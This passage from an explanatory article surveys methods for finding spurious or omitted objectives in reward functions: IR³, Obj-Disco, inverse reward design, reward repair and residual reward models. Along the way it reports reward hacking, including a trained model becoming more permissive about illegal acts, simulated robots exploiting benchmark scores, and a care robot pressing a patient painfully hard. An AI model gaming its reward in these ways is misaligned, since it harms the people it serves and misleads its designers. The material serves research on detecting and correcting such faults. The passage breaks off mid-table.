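To find out what a feature represents, they collect the passages in which it is most active and have a language model describe what the passages have in common.

The third stage looks for features that might be responsible for a known fault. It requires about 100 to 500 examples of the fault, such as answers that scored well only because they were padded. For each feature, the researchers calculate

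(average contribution on bad examples − average contribution in general) / standard deviation in general

and flag the feature if the result is above 2 and the feature raises the reward on the bad examples. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually contributes 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 1.1 on the padded answers. Its result is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for answering the question might contribute 2 points to both groups. Its result is zero, so the method leaves it alone despite its larger contribution.

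Beigi and colleagues tested this on three faults. The first was over-optimization of a proxy reward, with a second reward standing in for the true one. The others were a bias towards long answers and a habit of refusing harmless requests. The table shows the probability that a bad answer received a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Fault | Flagged features | Proxy reward alone | Simple rule for that fault |
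|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized proxy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusals | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The flagged features did better than the alternatives every time, though the margin was modest for long answers, where the simple rule already worked fairly well. For long answers, 22 of the flagged features fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Penalising the flagged features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent. This suggests that the features caused the fault.

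These results are for faults that somebody had already recognised. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the bad examples requires some idea of what the fault looks like, which limits the method's use for unexpected faults. People also have to judge which examples are bad, because the reconstructed reward doesn't distinguish padding as bad from answering the question as good. The method can flag only features that raise the reward, so it is suited to finding spurious rewards but can't flag an omitted objective, which contributes nothing to the reward.

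### More than one reconstruction

IR³ produces a single reward, although several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a range of plausible reward weights and narrow it over five rounds, each with new pairs of answers from the models before and after training. They tested this on models trained to be less toxic, where they knew the reward.

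A new model trained on the estimate from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating itself and breaking off in mid-sentence, because the estimate gave too little weight to coherent writing. Training on later estimates avoided this problem and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward. An auditor who reconstructs a reward from too little data could therefore blame the designers for a gap that exists only in the reconstruction.

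Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The reconstructed reward scored the trained model's answer higher than the old model's in only about 73 percent of pairs, and using a language model eight times as large barely helped.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) improved on ordinary reconstruction by concentrating on the pairs that the first estimate gets wrong or scores almost equally, since these have the most left to explain. The same idea can also be used to describe a reward in words.

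### Obj-Disco: a reward described in words

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that approximates a reward as a weighted sum of plain-English objectives such as "increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco needs more access than IR³ because it requires both the reward's score for each answer and checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved at several points during training. However, it doesn't need anyone to supply examples of a fault.

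Obj-Disco adds one objective at a time. Each round goes as follows:

1. It takes 100 random prompts and finds the 25 for which the objectives so far explain the reward worst.
2. A language model reads the answers to these prompts from successive checkpoints and suggests what training might be encouraging.
3. Another language model scores the answers on each suggestion. Obj-Disco picks the suggestion that most reduces the remaining error, using a late checkpoint that it did not use to fit the weights.
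4. It checks the winner before accepting it. Independent language models must give similar scores when they have only the description to go on, and the average score must follow a simple trend over training, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off.

Suppose a reward favours detailed answers and, to a lesser degree, answers that explain how to commit crimes. The first round would probably identify the preference for detail. The largest remaining errors would then be on prompts about crime, so the next round would show those prompts to the language model that makes the suggestions.

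The procedure resembles the earlier search for patterns in the residuals of people's ratings, where a pattern pointed to something the proxy lacked. Obj-Disco's residuals are instead the part of the proxy that the list of objectives cannot yet explain, so a pattern points to something the proxy rewards.

In controlled tests, Chen and colleagues built rewards from three known objectives, which for summaries were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. They then trained a new model on the objectives that Obj-Disco found. The new model earned more than 90 percent of the true reward that the original trained model earned, both in these tests and in others with published reward models. Two simpler methods did not consistently reach this level, though one, which involved asking for all the objectives at once, sometimes came close.

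Chen and colleagues describe this as capturing over 90 percent of reward behaviour, but the percentage includes whatever reward the model would have earned with no training. If an untrained model earned a reward of 0.7 and the original trained model earned 0.8, the untrained model would already score 87.5 percent. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that Obj-Disco explained 90 percent of the differences in reward between answers, or that it found every objective.

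A study with 16 people gave more direct evidence. Each person read an answer from an original trained model and chose the most similar of four other answers. Across 480 choices, people picked the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for the next-best method and 20.6 percent for the untrained model. The first figure is clearly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, but people still chose another answer almost two times in three.

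In a second study, 20 people looked at sample answers and tried to pick which of four descriptions matched the objective behind them. They were right 39.9 percent of the time with samples Obj-Disco had selected and 25.5 percent with random ones. So although a plain-English objective is easier to read than a neural network, it may not match what people see in the answers.

### Permissiveness about illegal acts

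Chen and colleagues also used Obj-Disco to look for an unplanned fault. They trained a language model with a published reward model for helpfulness, using conversations from a dataset about harmlessness. One run found three objectives:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice | 0.35 |
| Increase response length and verbosity | 0.27 |
| Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

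The third has a small weight, so someone who looked only at the main changes could easily miss it. Chen and colleagues ran the method 34 times and had a language model judge whether each list included a misaligned objective.

| Method | Runs that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Obj-Disco, choosing from 15 prepared objectives | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco, with prompts chosen at random | 32.4% |
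| Generating many objectives and filtering them | 20.6% |
| Asking for all objectives at once | 0% |

Obj-Disco found the problem most often, but it still missed it in 14 of the 34 runs, and its lead over the version with prepared objectives could be due to chance. The runs also differed in their details. One of them listed reduced endorsement of illegal activities, with a weight of 0.03, alongside more prejudiced language. An auditor should therefore run the method several times and check the answers themselves, as Chen and colleagues did with samples from the final model.

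Intermediate checkpoints seemed to help Obj-Disco. The full method found serious misaligned behaviour in three of four runs, while a version that used only the first and last models found it in one of four. Four runs are too few to be sure that the checkpoints made the difference, but the question matters for independent audits because companies rarely give outsiders any intermediate checkpoints.

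In one run, the misaligned objective was to give more detail about illegal activities. Chen and colleagues replaced it with an objective to reduce help with illegal or harmful acts, then trained a new model. Ten further runs found nothing misaligned. If the fault had been as easy to detect as before, the chance of ten misses in a row would have been about 1 in 7,000, so the fault had probably disappeared or become much weaker.

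### Comparing the recovered reward with what people intended

Neither IR³ nor Obj-Disco can determine what a reward should have contained. The reward model in the last example was supposed to measure helpfulness, and a permissive answer to a question about crime may well help the person who asked. Such an answer counts as a fault only because the judge also expected the model to avoid assisting with crimes.

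To find an omission, designers have to set the recovered reward beside a statement of what they wanted. Chen and colleagues mention several such statements, including OpenAI's Model Spec and the 23 rules that DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow. Suppose the designers in the example had written that they wanted specific advice, accurate facts and no help with crimes. The comparison would look like this:

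| Property | Stated intention | Recovered reward | Possible diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific advice | Wanted | Rewarded | None |
| Length | Not mentioned | Rewarded | Spurious reward |
| Help with crimes | Unwanted | Rewarded | Omitted objective, or a spurious reward |
| Accurate facts | Wanted | Absent | Omitted objective |

The diagnosis for length is plausible, since *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. The row on crime is harder to interpret. The reward may have favoured criminal content itself, or it may have favoured full answers to every question and had no term for harm. A penalty for harm might fix either problem.

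The absence of accuracy from the results suggests, but does not prove, that the reward left it out. The search may have stopped too soon, or accuracy may have been part of what the method called specificity. The reward may also have favoured accurate answers that the model could not produce, as with the film quotation. Accuracy would then not have changed, and an auditor comparing the two models would find no sign that it was rewarded.

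Designers who have the reward model can check whether it ignores accuracy by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy. If it scores them equally, the reward ignores accuracy. OpenAI used a similar comparison, between outputs with and without words for creatures, to investigate one of its own models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates this kind of test by proposing reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another and keeping those that survive counterfactual checks. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six ways in which a policy might exploit one reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

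A recovered reward can sometimes remind people of a value they forgot to write down. Another run of Obj-Disco on the helpfulness example listed an objective to provide more "explicit personal or sensitive details". Designers whose statement didn't mention privacy might read this and realise that they cared about it. They would get no such reminder about a value that the reward ignored. For example, they might not want people to become dependent on the chatbot. If neither their statement nor the recovered reward mentions dependence, comparing the two will not reveal that anything is missing.

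## Inferring the intended reward from the one the designer wrote

The proxy reward is evidence of what its designers wanted, in addition to any written statement of their aims. They chose it over other rewards they could have written, and they normally tried it out somewhere first. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses that choice to infer the intended reward. The method needs the proxy and the environments the designer had in mind, but not an anomaly in the system's behaviour, so designers can apply it before the system has done anything wrong.

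### From a proxy to a range of true rewards

The method rests on the assumption that designers are likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the environments they considered. This assumption roughly fits the driving researchers who told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their rewards until the car drove acceptably. It covers only the environments the designer considered, so if a designer tested a driving reward on dry roads, its success there is little guide to what the designer wants on wet ones.

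To write the assumption in symbols, let w be the weights of the true reward, p the weights of the proxy and M the environment the designer considered. Let φ(p) be the average amount of each feature that a robot collects in M when it optimizes p. The true value of that behaviour is the weighted sum w·φ(p). Then

P(p | w, M) = exp(β × w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. When β is zero, every proxy is equally likely, and when β is large, the designer almost always picks the best one. This is Boltzmann rationality again, applied to writing a reward instead of acting.

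Bayes' rule reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(p)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of each true reward before anyone looks at the proxy. The result, called the posterior, is a probability for every candidate true reward. Z(w) is the normalizing constant, which makes the probabilities of all the proxies add up to 1:

Z(w) = sum, over every proxy q the designer could have written, of exp(β × w·φ(q))

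The proxy enters these formulas only through φ(p), the behaviour it produces in M, so the weight it gives to anything M doesn't contain has no effect on the result.

### Lava the designer never tested

Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot a reward with no term for lava. Before seeing this reward, we think the designer is equally likely to mind lava or be indifferent to it. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the designer could have written only two proxies, one with no lava term and one that penalises lava, and that β = 1.

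If the designer tried only scenes without lava, both proxies produced the same routes. Either kind of designer was then equally likely to write either proxy, so the odds stay even.

Suppose one scene did contain lava. The lava-blind proxy sends the robot straight across the lava, and the other sends it around. The table gives the true value of each route.

| Designer | Route across the lava | Detour |
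|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to lava | 5 | 4 |
| Averse to lava | 2 | 4 |

The probability of choosing the lava-blind proxy is

indifferent designer: e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.73

averse designer: e² / (e² + e⁴) = 0.12

With even prior odds, the probability that this designer minds lava is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.73), or about 14 percent. The probability stays above zero because the model allows for designers who sometimes choose badly.

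The absence of a value from the reward is evidence of what the designer wanted only if that value mattered in the scenes the designer tested. Someone looking for an omitted objective therefore needs to know what the designer tested as well as what the reward contains. If a missing term would have changed the behaviour in many of the test scenes, the designer probably left it out on purpose, but if it would have made no difference in any of them, the designer could easily have overlooked it.

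An outsider may struggle to get this information. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending a run, so the researchers had to ask the other nine groups for details.

### Approximating the normalizing constant

Without Z, comparing e² with e⁵ directly would wrongly put the probability of aversion at 4.7 percent instead of 14. Worse, the answer would depend on irrelevant details. If the averse designer valued every route 3 points more, perhaps because they enjoy watching the robot, the direct comparison would give 50 percent. With Z, the extra points cancel because they raise the values of the chosen and rejected proxies equally.

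Z is easy to calculate for two proxies, but in a realistic problem any combination of weights is a possible proxy. Each term in the sum requires working out how a robot would behave under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways around this problem.

One is to sample. They draw a limited number of proxies q₁, q₂ and so on at random, and add the candidate true reward w to the list:

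Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w·φ(w)) + sum over the sample of exp(β × w·φ(qᵢ))

(The paper omits the exponential and β from the first term, apparently by mistake.) The paper reports that including w helped. This is probably because the comparison then includes the best behaviour possible under w, which a random sample could miss.

The other approximation replaces the proxies with the routes the robot could take:

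Z(w) ≈ (sum over all routes ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

where φ(ξ) is the amount of each feature along route ξ. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The calculation proceeds as if the designer had given β demonstrations, each with the feature amounts φ(p). Greater trust in the designer amounts to a larger number of imaginary demonstrations.

In the lava example, the route-based approximation is exact when β is 1, because there are two routes and one proxy for each. When β is 2, the probability of aversion is 2.0 percent using the exact sum and 2.6 percent using the approximation.

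### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a grid called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map, which represents what the designer had in mind, was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. There were four conditions:

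| Condition | What the robot measures in each cell | Why the proxy fails on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Nobody ever tested the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, which always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers whose typical values depend on the terrain | The designer fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples, none of them lava |
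| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier has no category for lava |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used either approximation and then planned cautiously. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell, and report the results in a chart without exact figures. The cautious robots reliably avoided lava when they had terrain indicators. They did about as well with raw observations, although no feature stood for lava and the designer had forgotten that it might exist.

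All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It labels every cell before the reward scores it, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell on the map as the target, and a robot would head for that cell. The inference was also harder. With raw observations, the proxy was a weighted sum of the same numbers that the inference used, but the classifier's labels depended on those numbers in a more complicated way. The inference therefore had to find a weighted sum that reproduced the behaviour before it could work out which weights were uncertain.

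The measure counts only lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The experiments therefore show that the robots were cautious, but not how much useful work they still did.

The Lavaland robots' caution came from how they planned, not from inferring that lava was bad. With inverse reward design, they inferred only that the proxy reward was no guide to lava's value. Suppose a route across lava is worth 8 points plus the unknown value of lava, which is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and the way round is worth 6. The lava route is worth 8 on average, so a robot that maximized expected reward would cross. The Lavaland robots instead sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. The lava route is worth −2 in the worst case, so they would go round.

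Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. For a diagnosis, the posterior can therefore supply a list of features on which the designer's wishes remain unknown, but someone still has to say which of them matter.

Planning for the worst case raises two further problems. The first is that the comparison between plans depends on what counts as zero reward. If the designers measure every plan relative to plan A, then plan A is worth zero under every sampled reward, and the robot will choose it unless another plan beats it under all of them. Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map. The second problem is whether to take the worst case once for the whole route or separately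 at each step. They found it much safer to do so at each step. To protect a whole route, a single sampled reward has to assign a low value to every kind of terrain at once, and a limited sample may not contain such a reward.

### Adding a complaint to the evidence

Inverse reward design can also take account of an anomaly once somebody has judged it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many human reactions as choices between things the robot could do. Writing a proxy is one such choice. Others are picking the better of two routes, pushing a robot's arm aside and switching the robot off. Each has a likelihood of the same form:

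P(choice | w) = exp(β × true value of the chosen behaviour) / sum of the same expression over all the options

If the choices are independent once we know w, the likelihoods multiply.

Suppose the designer never tested the robot near lava, so aversion and indifference to lava are equally likely. The robot then crosses some lava, and the designer objects that it should have taken the detour. With the values from the table, an averse designer would prefer the detour with probability 0.88 and an indifferent one with probability 0.27. The probability of aversion therefore rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77 percent.

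If the designer had already seen the robot cross lava in a test scene and kept the proxy, the estimate would start at 14 percent, and the same objection would raise it only to 35 percent, because the earlier choice still counts as evidence that the designer didn't mind.

The robot's crossing enters the formula only as one of the options. What changes the odds is the person's preference.

A stronger reaction can be stronger evidence. Jeon and colleagues model switching a robot off as preferring that it stand still for the rest of the run. Suppose standing still is worth 1 both to a designer who is averse to lava and to one who is indifferent to it. The averse designer would switch the robot off with probability 0.27. The indifferent one would do so with probability 0.02, because it would mean giving up the whole trip to prevent a lava crossing they don't mind. Switching the robot off therefore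 raises the probability that the designer is averse from 50 to 94 percent.

These figures depend on knowing which options the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A complaint would then compare what the robot did with what the person expected, and that expectation may not have been recorded. If the investigator guesses it wrongly, the inferred reward will be wrong.

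Jeon and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence in a case study with a robot arm. The arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person, and they considered 1,371 ways to weight these three features. A proxy that weighted them equally worked perfectly in two environments. Many other combinations produced the same movements there, but some of them brought the arm too close to the person or the table in other environments. The designer then improved one movement that stayed unnecessarily near the table and compared two others. Every combination that remained produced the right movement in all four environments. However, the true reward was among the 1,371 combinations from the start, and no feature was missing.

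### Asking the designer before something goes wrong

Designers could also answer questions before release instead of waiting for complaints. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a program to buy plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job done. Later it buys an overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

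Ordinary inverse reward design can't prevent this, because Alice's final proxy shows only that the $7 flight was the best one available. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the designer choose between proxies that all give imperfect results. For example, of two proxies that ignore stopovers, one might pick the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she prefers the proxy that picks the daytime one, which shows that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to her.

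Several choices from small sets of proxies can reveal more than a single choice from a large set. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of four proxies can give only four answers, while a series of paired comparisons can distinguish all 24 possible rankings. The program selects each question to maximize the expected information from the answer. It can also fix most of the weights and ask the designer to set one or two, for instance with sliders.

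In simulations with 20 features, as few as five questions using small sets of randomly chosen proxies led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions carefully improved the results further. But the simulated designers answered according to the same formula, with the same β, that the program used to interpret their answers. Real people might answer less predictably, and Mindermann and colleagues did no user study.

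Questions about a single environment also can't reveal the weight of a feature that the environment doesn't contain. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program look for new environments where the designer's response would most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. The designer then revises the proxy to work there. In a simulated driving task, this exposed faults faster than picking environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. One crash occurred on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

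He and Dragan also tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed driving rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road, and the rewards designed with their method caused the fewest violations. Some of the failures that the experts rated worst involved none of the seven, including several in which the car narrowly missed another vehicle. Checking only for known violations would not have caught these failures, but a person watching the car could object to them.

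Their method also lets the designer add a feature partway through. The program then repeats the inference over every earlier proxy with the new feature included. If the designer adds a lava term, for example, the program calculates how much lava the robot crossed under each old proxy. Scenes without lava don't change the odds that the designer wants the robot to avoid it, while a scene in which the robot crossed lava and the designer left the proxy unchanged lowers them. This directly tests whether the earlier scenes ever involved a newly suspected value, provided that they were recorded in enough detail to measure it.

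In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) asked a simulated designer questions that each covered several environments. The program found the exact reward after 10 to 30 rounds of inference, depending on how Liampas grouped the environments. When each question covered only one environment, it came close after about 50 rounds but never found the exact reward. When some features appeared only in later environments, it needed about 40 rounds. These features weren't truly unforeseen, because the reward had a weight for each of them from the start and their values were zero in the early environments.

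Liampas also found that, while the reward was still uncertain, the cautious robots earned much less reward than they could have, and some stayed near their starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and notes that an extreme version could choose a harmful action over a useful one if the harm was certain and the benefit was not.

### A separate reward for each environment

Designers often find that a change that fixes one environment breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate proxy for each environment and then combine the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods:

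P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(p₁ | w, M₁) × P(p₂ | w, M₂) × …

A proxy reward written for a scene with a vase but no people gives information about vases, and its weight on people has no effect. The designer therefore needs to think only about what is in that scene.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who tuned rewards for a grid world and 60 who tuned them for a simulated robot arm. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate proxies took 51.4 percent less time than writing one proxy for all the environments, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. In the grid world, treating a single shared proxy as evidence, as inverse reward design does, worked better than taking it literally, but separate proxies still did better. These studies are better evidence than the simulations because real people wrote the rewards.

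Further studies with a wider range of grids found smaller reductions, of 25.7 percent in time and 43.6 percent in regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, designers had to weigh all of them each time, and separate proxies did about as well as a shared one. Designers took longer in environments where few rewards produced the right route, but the rewards they wrote there generalized better because fewer alternatives fit.

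Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route and asked them for a reward that would reproduce it, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The studies therefore test how well people can express a preference they have been given, but not whether they would forget one of their own.

Separate proxies can also contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, point out that multiplying likelihoods is then unreliable, because every candidate reward is very improbable according to at least one source. They propose keeping a wider range of rewards by simulating mixtures of the behaviour that two conflicting proxies produce and inferring a reward from each mixture. A robot that follows any of these rewards gets a true return no worse than it would under the worse of the two proxies.

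How wide the range should be depends on what kind of mistake the designer might have made. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One proxy gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. If one of the proxies is right, the robot should make dough, which keeps cake and toast possible. But if both 3-point rewards are errors, the person wants pasta, and making dough uses up the flour. No method could both make dough and save the flour, and they found that their main method makes dough while a more cautious version leaves the flour alone.

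An omission shared by both proxies is harder to catch, because their agreement looks like confirmation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources narrows the possible rewards whenever each can rule out something the other can't. But most kinds of evidence from a single environment appear to fail to rule out similar sets of rewards, so using several environments helps here too.

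### When the designer doesn't fit the model

Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a reward whose prior probability is zero. If none of the candidate rewards has a term for noise, no proxy, question or complaint will lead to the conclusion that the designer minds noise. The candidates don't need a named feature for everything, since the raw observations in Lavaland were enough to make lava look unfamiliar. But some combination of the available measurements has to come close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot recorded each terrain as a colour code, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would come close.

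This problem can occur even when the posterior concentrates on a few rewards. In one experiment, Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a true reward that included interactions between features, but let the program consider only weighted sums of them. The program became nearly certain of its answer and still made poor decisions in new environments.

The same concern applies to methods that use uncertainty to detect a fault. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a system more cautious where its value estimates disagree or where people's ratings vary, assuming that these differences limit how wrong the reward can be. If all the raters overlook the broken crockery, their ratings may agree perfectly and so fail to reveal the fault.

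Inverse reward design also assumes that designers' mistakes are unsystematic, so that a worse proxy is always a less likely choice. A designer who never noticed the lava in a test scene breaks this assumption. Suppose an averse designer has a 50 percent chance of overlooking the lava and choosing as an indifferent designer would. The probability that the averse designer writes the lava-blind proxy is then halfway between 0.12 and 0.73, or 0.43. Given that proxy, the probability that the designer is averse rises from 14 percent to 37 percent.

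The discrepancy grows with more scenes. If a designer wrote a separate proxy for each of ten such scenes and none mentioned lava, the standard formula would put the odds that the designer is averse to lava at about 1 in 75 million. But someone who overlooks lava once may overlook it every time. If there is a 50 percent chance that an averse designer would overlook it in all ten scenes, the probability of aversion is still about one third. Leaving a feature out of the proxy is therefore weaker evidence against aversion than the formula suggests, unless somebody can confirm that the designer considered that feature.

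Designers may choose a poor reward even when they look carefully. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a small test problem for which earlier research had found that practitioners struggle to design rewards. Lowering β allows for more such mistakes, but it makes every choice less informative without identifying the mistaken ones.

The designer may increasingly be a language model rather than a person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes several rewards, trains a policy on each, keeps the best reward and revises it. This process is called iterative reward design, which has the same initials as inverse reward design. One such system, Eureka, generated eight rewards in a round and kept the one whose policy scored highest on a benchmark. In some ways this suits inverse reward design well, because the choice does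 depend on behaviour in known environments and, with only eight options on record, the normalising constant Z is a short sum.

But the inference would recover whatever the selection favoured, which in Eureka's case is the benchmark score, itself a proxy. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Choosing a reward by its benchmark score gives no evidence that anyone objects to such behaviour, so the evidence would have to come from people who judge it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to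 Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such judgements to correct a proxy, without assuming that its designer chose well.

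## Learning a correction from human comparisons

Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence of what its designer wanted. Designers can also treat it as a rough draft and use people's judgements to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. They write

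true reward = proxy reward + correction

The equation holds for any proxy, because any two reward functions differ by some correction. But the method relies on the proxy being right in most situations, which would make the correction easier to learn than a whole reward. When the researchers started from a random reward with no information about the task, the method did not reach near-optimal behaviour.

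A neural network computes the correction for each step from the action and the situations before and after it. Nobody has to list candidate features, but the network can use only information recorded in the system's observations.

### The repair loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the proxy alone.
2. Record some runs of this policy and an equal number of runs of a reference policy, such as an older controller.
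3. Pair every run of one policy with every run of the other, and ask people which run in each pair they prefer.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier ones, fit a new correction to the whole set, and add it to the original proxy.

The reference policy can be poor, as long as it behaves differently enough to provide a contrast. In the experiments, an untrained policy that acted more or less at random worked almost as well as a sensible one.

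### Which run to change

To fit the correction, the method assumes that the log-odds of preferring one run to another equal the difference in their total true reward. Suppose the proxy gives a bad run 14 points and a reference run 10, but people prefer the reference run 90 percent of the time. The reference run's true reward should then be log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, higher than the bad run's. Because the proxy scores the reference run 4 points lower, the correction has to raise its score by 6.2 points relative to the bad run's. If people preferred the reference run only 75 percent of the time, the correction would be 5.1 points.

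People's choices between two runs don't determine whether a correction should lower the reward for one or raise it for the other. The table shows three corrections that fit those choices equally well. It also includes a third run that nobody has seen yet.

| Correction | Bad run | Reference run | Unseen run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Lower the bad run | 7.8 | 10 | 12 |
| Raise the reference run | 14 | 16.2 | 12 |
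| Change both equally | 10.9 | 13.1 | 12 |

If the correction lowers the bad run's reward, the next policy tries the unseen run, which people can then judge. The other two corrections give the reference run the highest reward, so the next policy copies it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues settle the matter with a loss (a quantity that training minimizes) made of three parts:

- *Fit.* The standard loss for preferences, which is high when the corrected reward predicts people's choices badly.
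- *Pairs the original proxy ranks correctly.* A penalty on the squared correction to both runs.
- *Pairs the original proxy ranks wrongly.* A penalty on the squared correction to the preferred run only.

The proxy ranks the example pair wrongly, so the last penalty applies. Before weighting, this penalty adds 38.4 to the loss if the correction raises the reference run's reward by 6.2 points, and 9.6 if it raises the reference run's reward and lowers the bad run's by 3.1 points each. Lowering only the bad run's reward adds nothing, so the method does that.

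This assumes that the proxy errs by giving too much reward. The assumption holds for a spurious reward or an omitted harm. For example, a proxy without a breakage term overrates every run that breaks something. But an omitted benefit makes the proxy underrate good runs. The researchers therefore divide both penalties by the number of pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, so that people's answers count for more as they accumulate.

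The loop can still stop too soon. Suppose people would like a fourth run best because of some benefit the proxy omits, but the proxy gives it only 9 points. After the first correction, the policy switches to the run worth 12. If people prefer that run to the reference run, their preference matches the proxy's ranking, so nothing prompts another change and nobody sees the fourth run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. They prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof requires ideal conditions, including preferences without noise. A variant that deliberately explores has a stronger guarantee, but only if the true return is a weighted sum of known features, and they did not use it in their main experiments.

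### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, proposed the same sum of a proxy and a learned correction at about the same time, mainly for robots. They fit the correction with the standard preference loss, and limit it to between −1 and 1 at each step instead of setting a rule about which run to change. Lowering one run's reward and raising the other's can therefore shift the gap between them by at most 2 points per step, so a shift of 6.2 points requires runs of at least four steps. People compare short clips of the robot's own behaviour during training, and there is no reference policy.

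Several of the proxies omitted something essential. For simulated walking robots, the proxy rewarded an upright torso but not forward movement, so the correction had to supply the whole incentive to walk. For a robot arm that had to pick up a block and take it to a target, the proxy measured only the distance between the hand and the block. In both cases, robots learned faster with the corrected proxy than with a reward learned from scratch. After the same amount of training, a real arm succeeded in 95 percent of pick-up trials with the corrected proxy and in none with the reward learned from scratch. One simulated arm eventually succeeded every time even though its proxy had the wrong sign.

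Almost all of these results come from simulated preferences, generated from a known true reward. In the one exception, five volunteers taught a simulated arm to open a window, using up to 400 comparisons. The corrected proxy again did better than learning from scratch. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so the volunteers may partly have been following that number.

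### Four faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repair method in four simulations. Pan and colleagues had used three of them, which model a pandemic, diabetes and traffic, to study the effect of more capable optimizers. The fourth, a tomato garden, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).

| Simulation | True reward | Proxy reward | What a policy trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|---|
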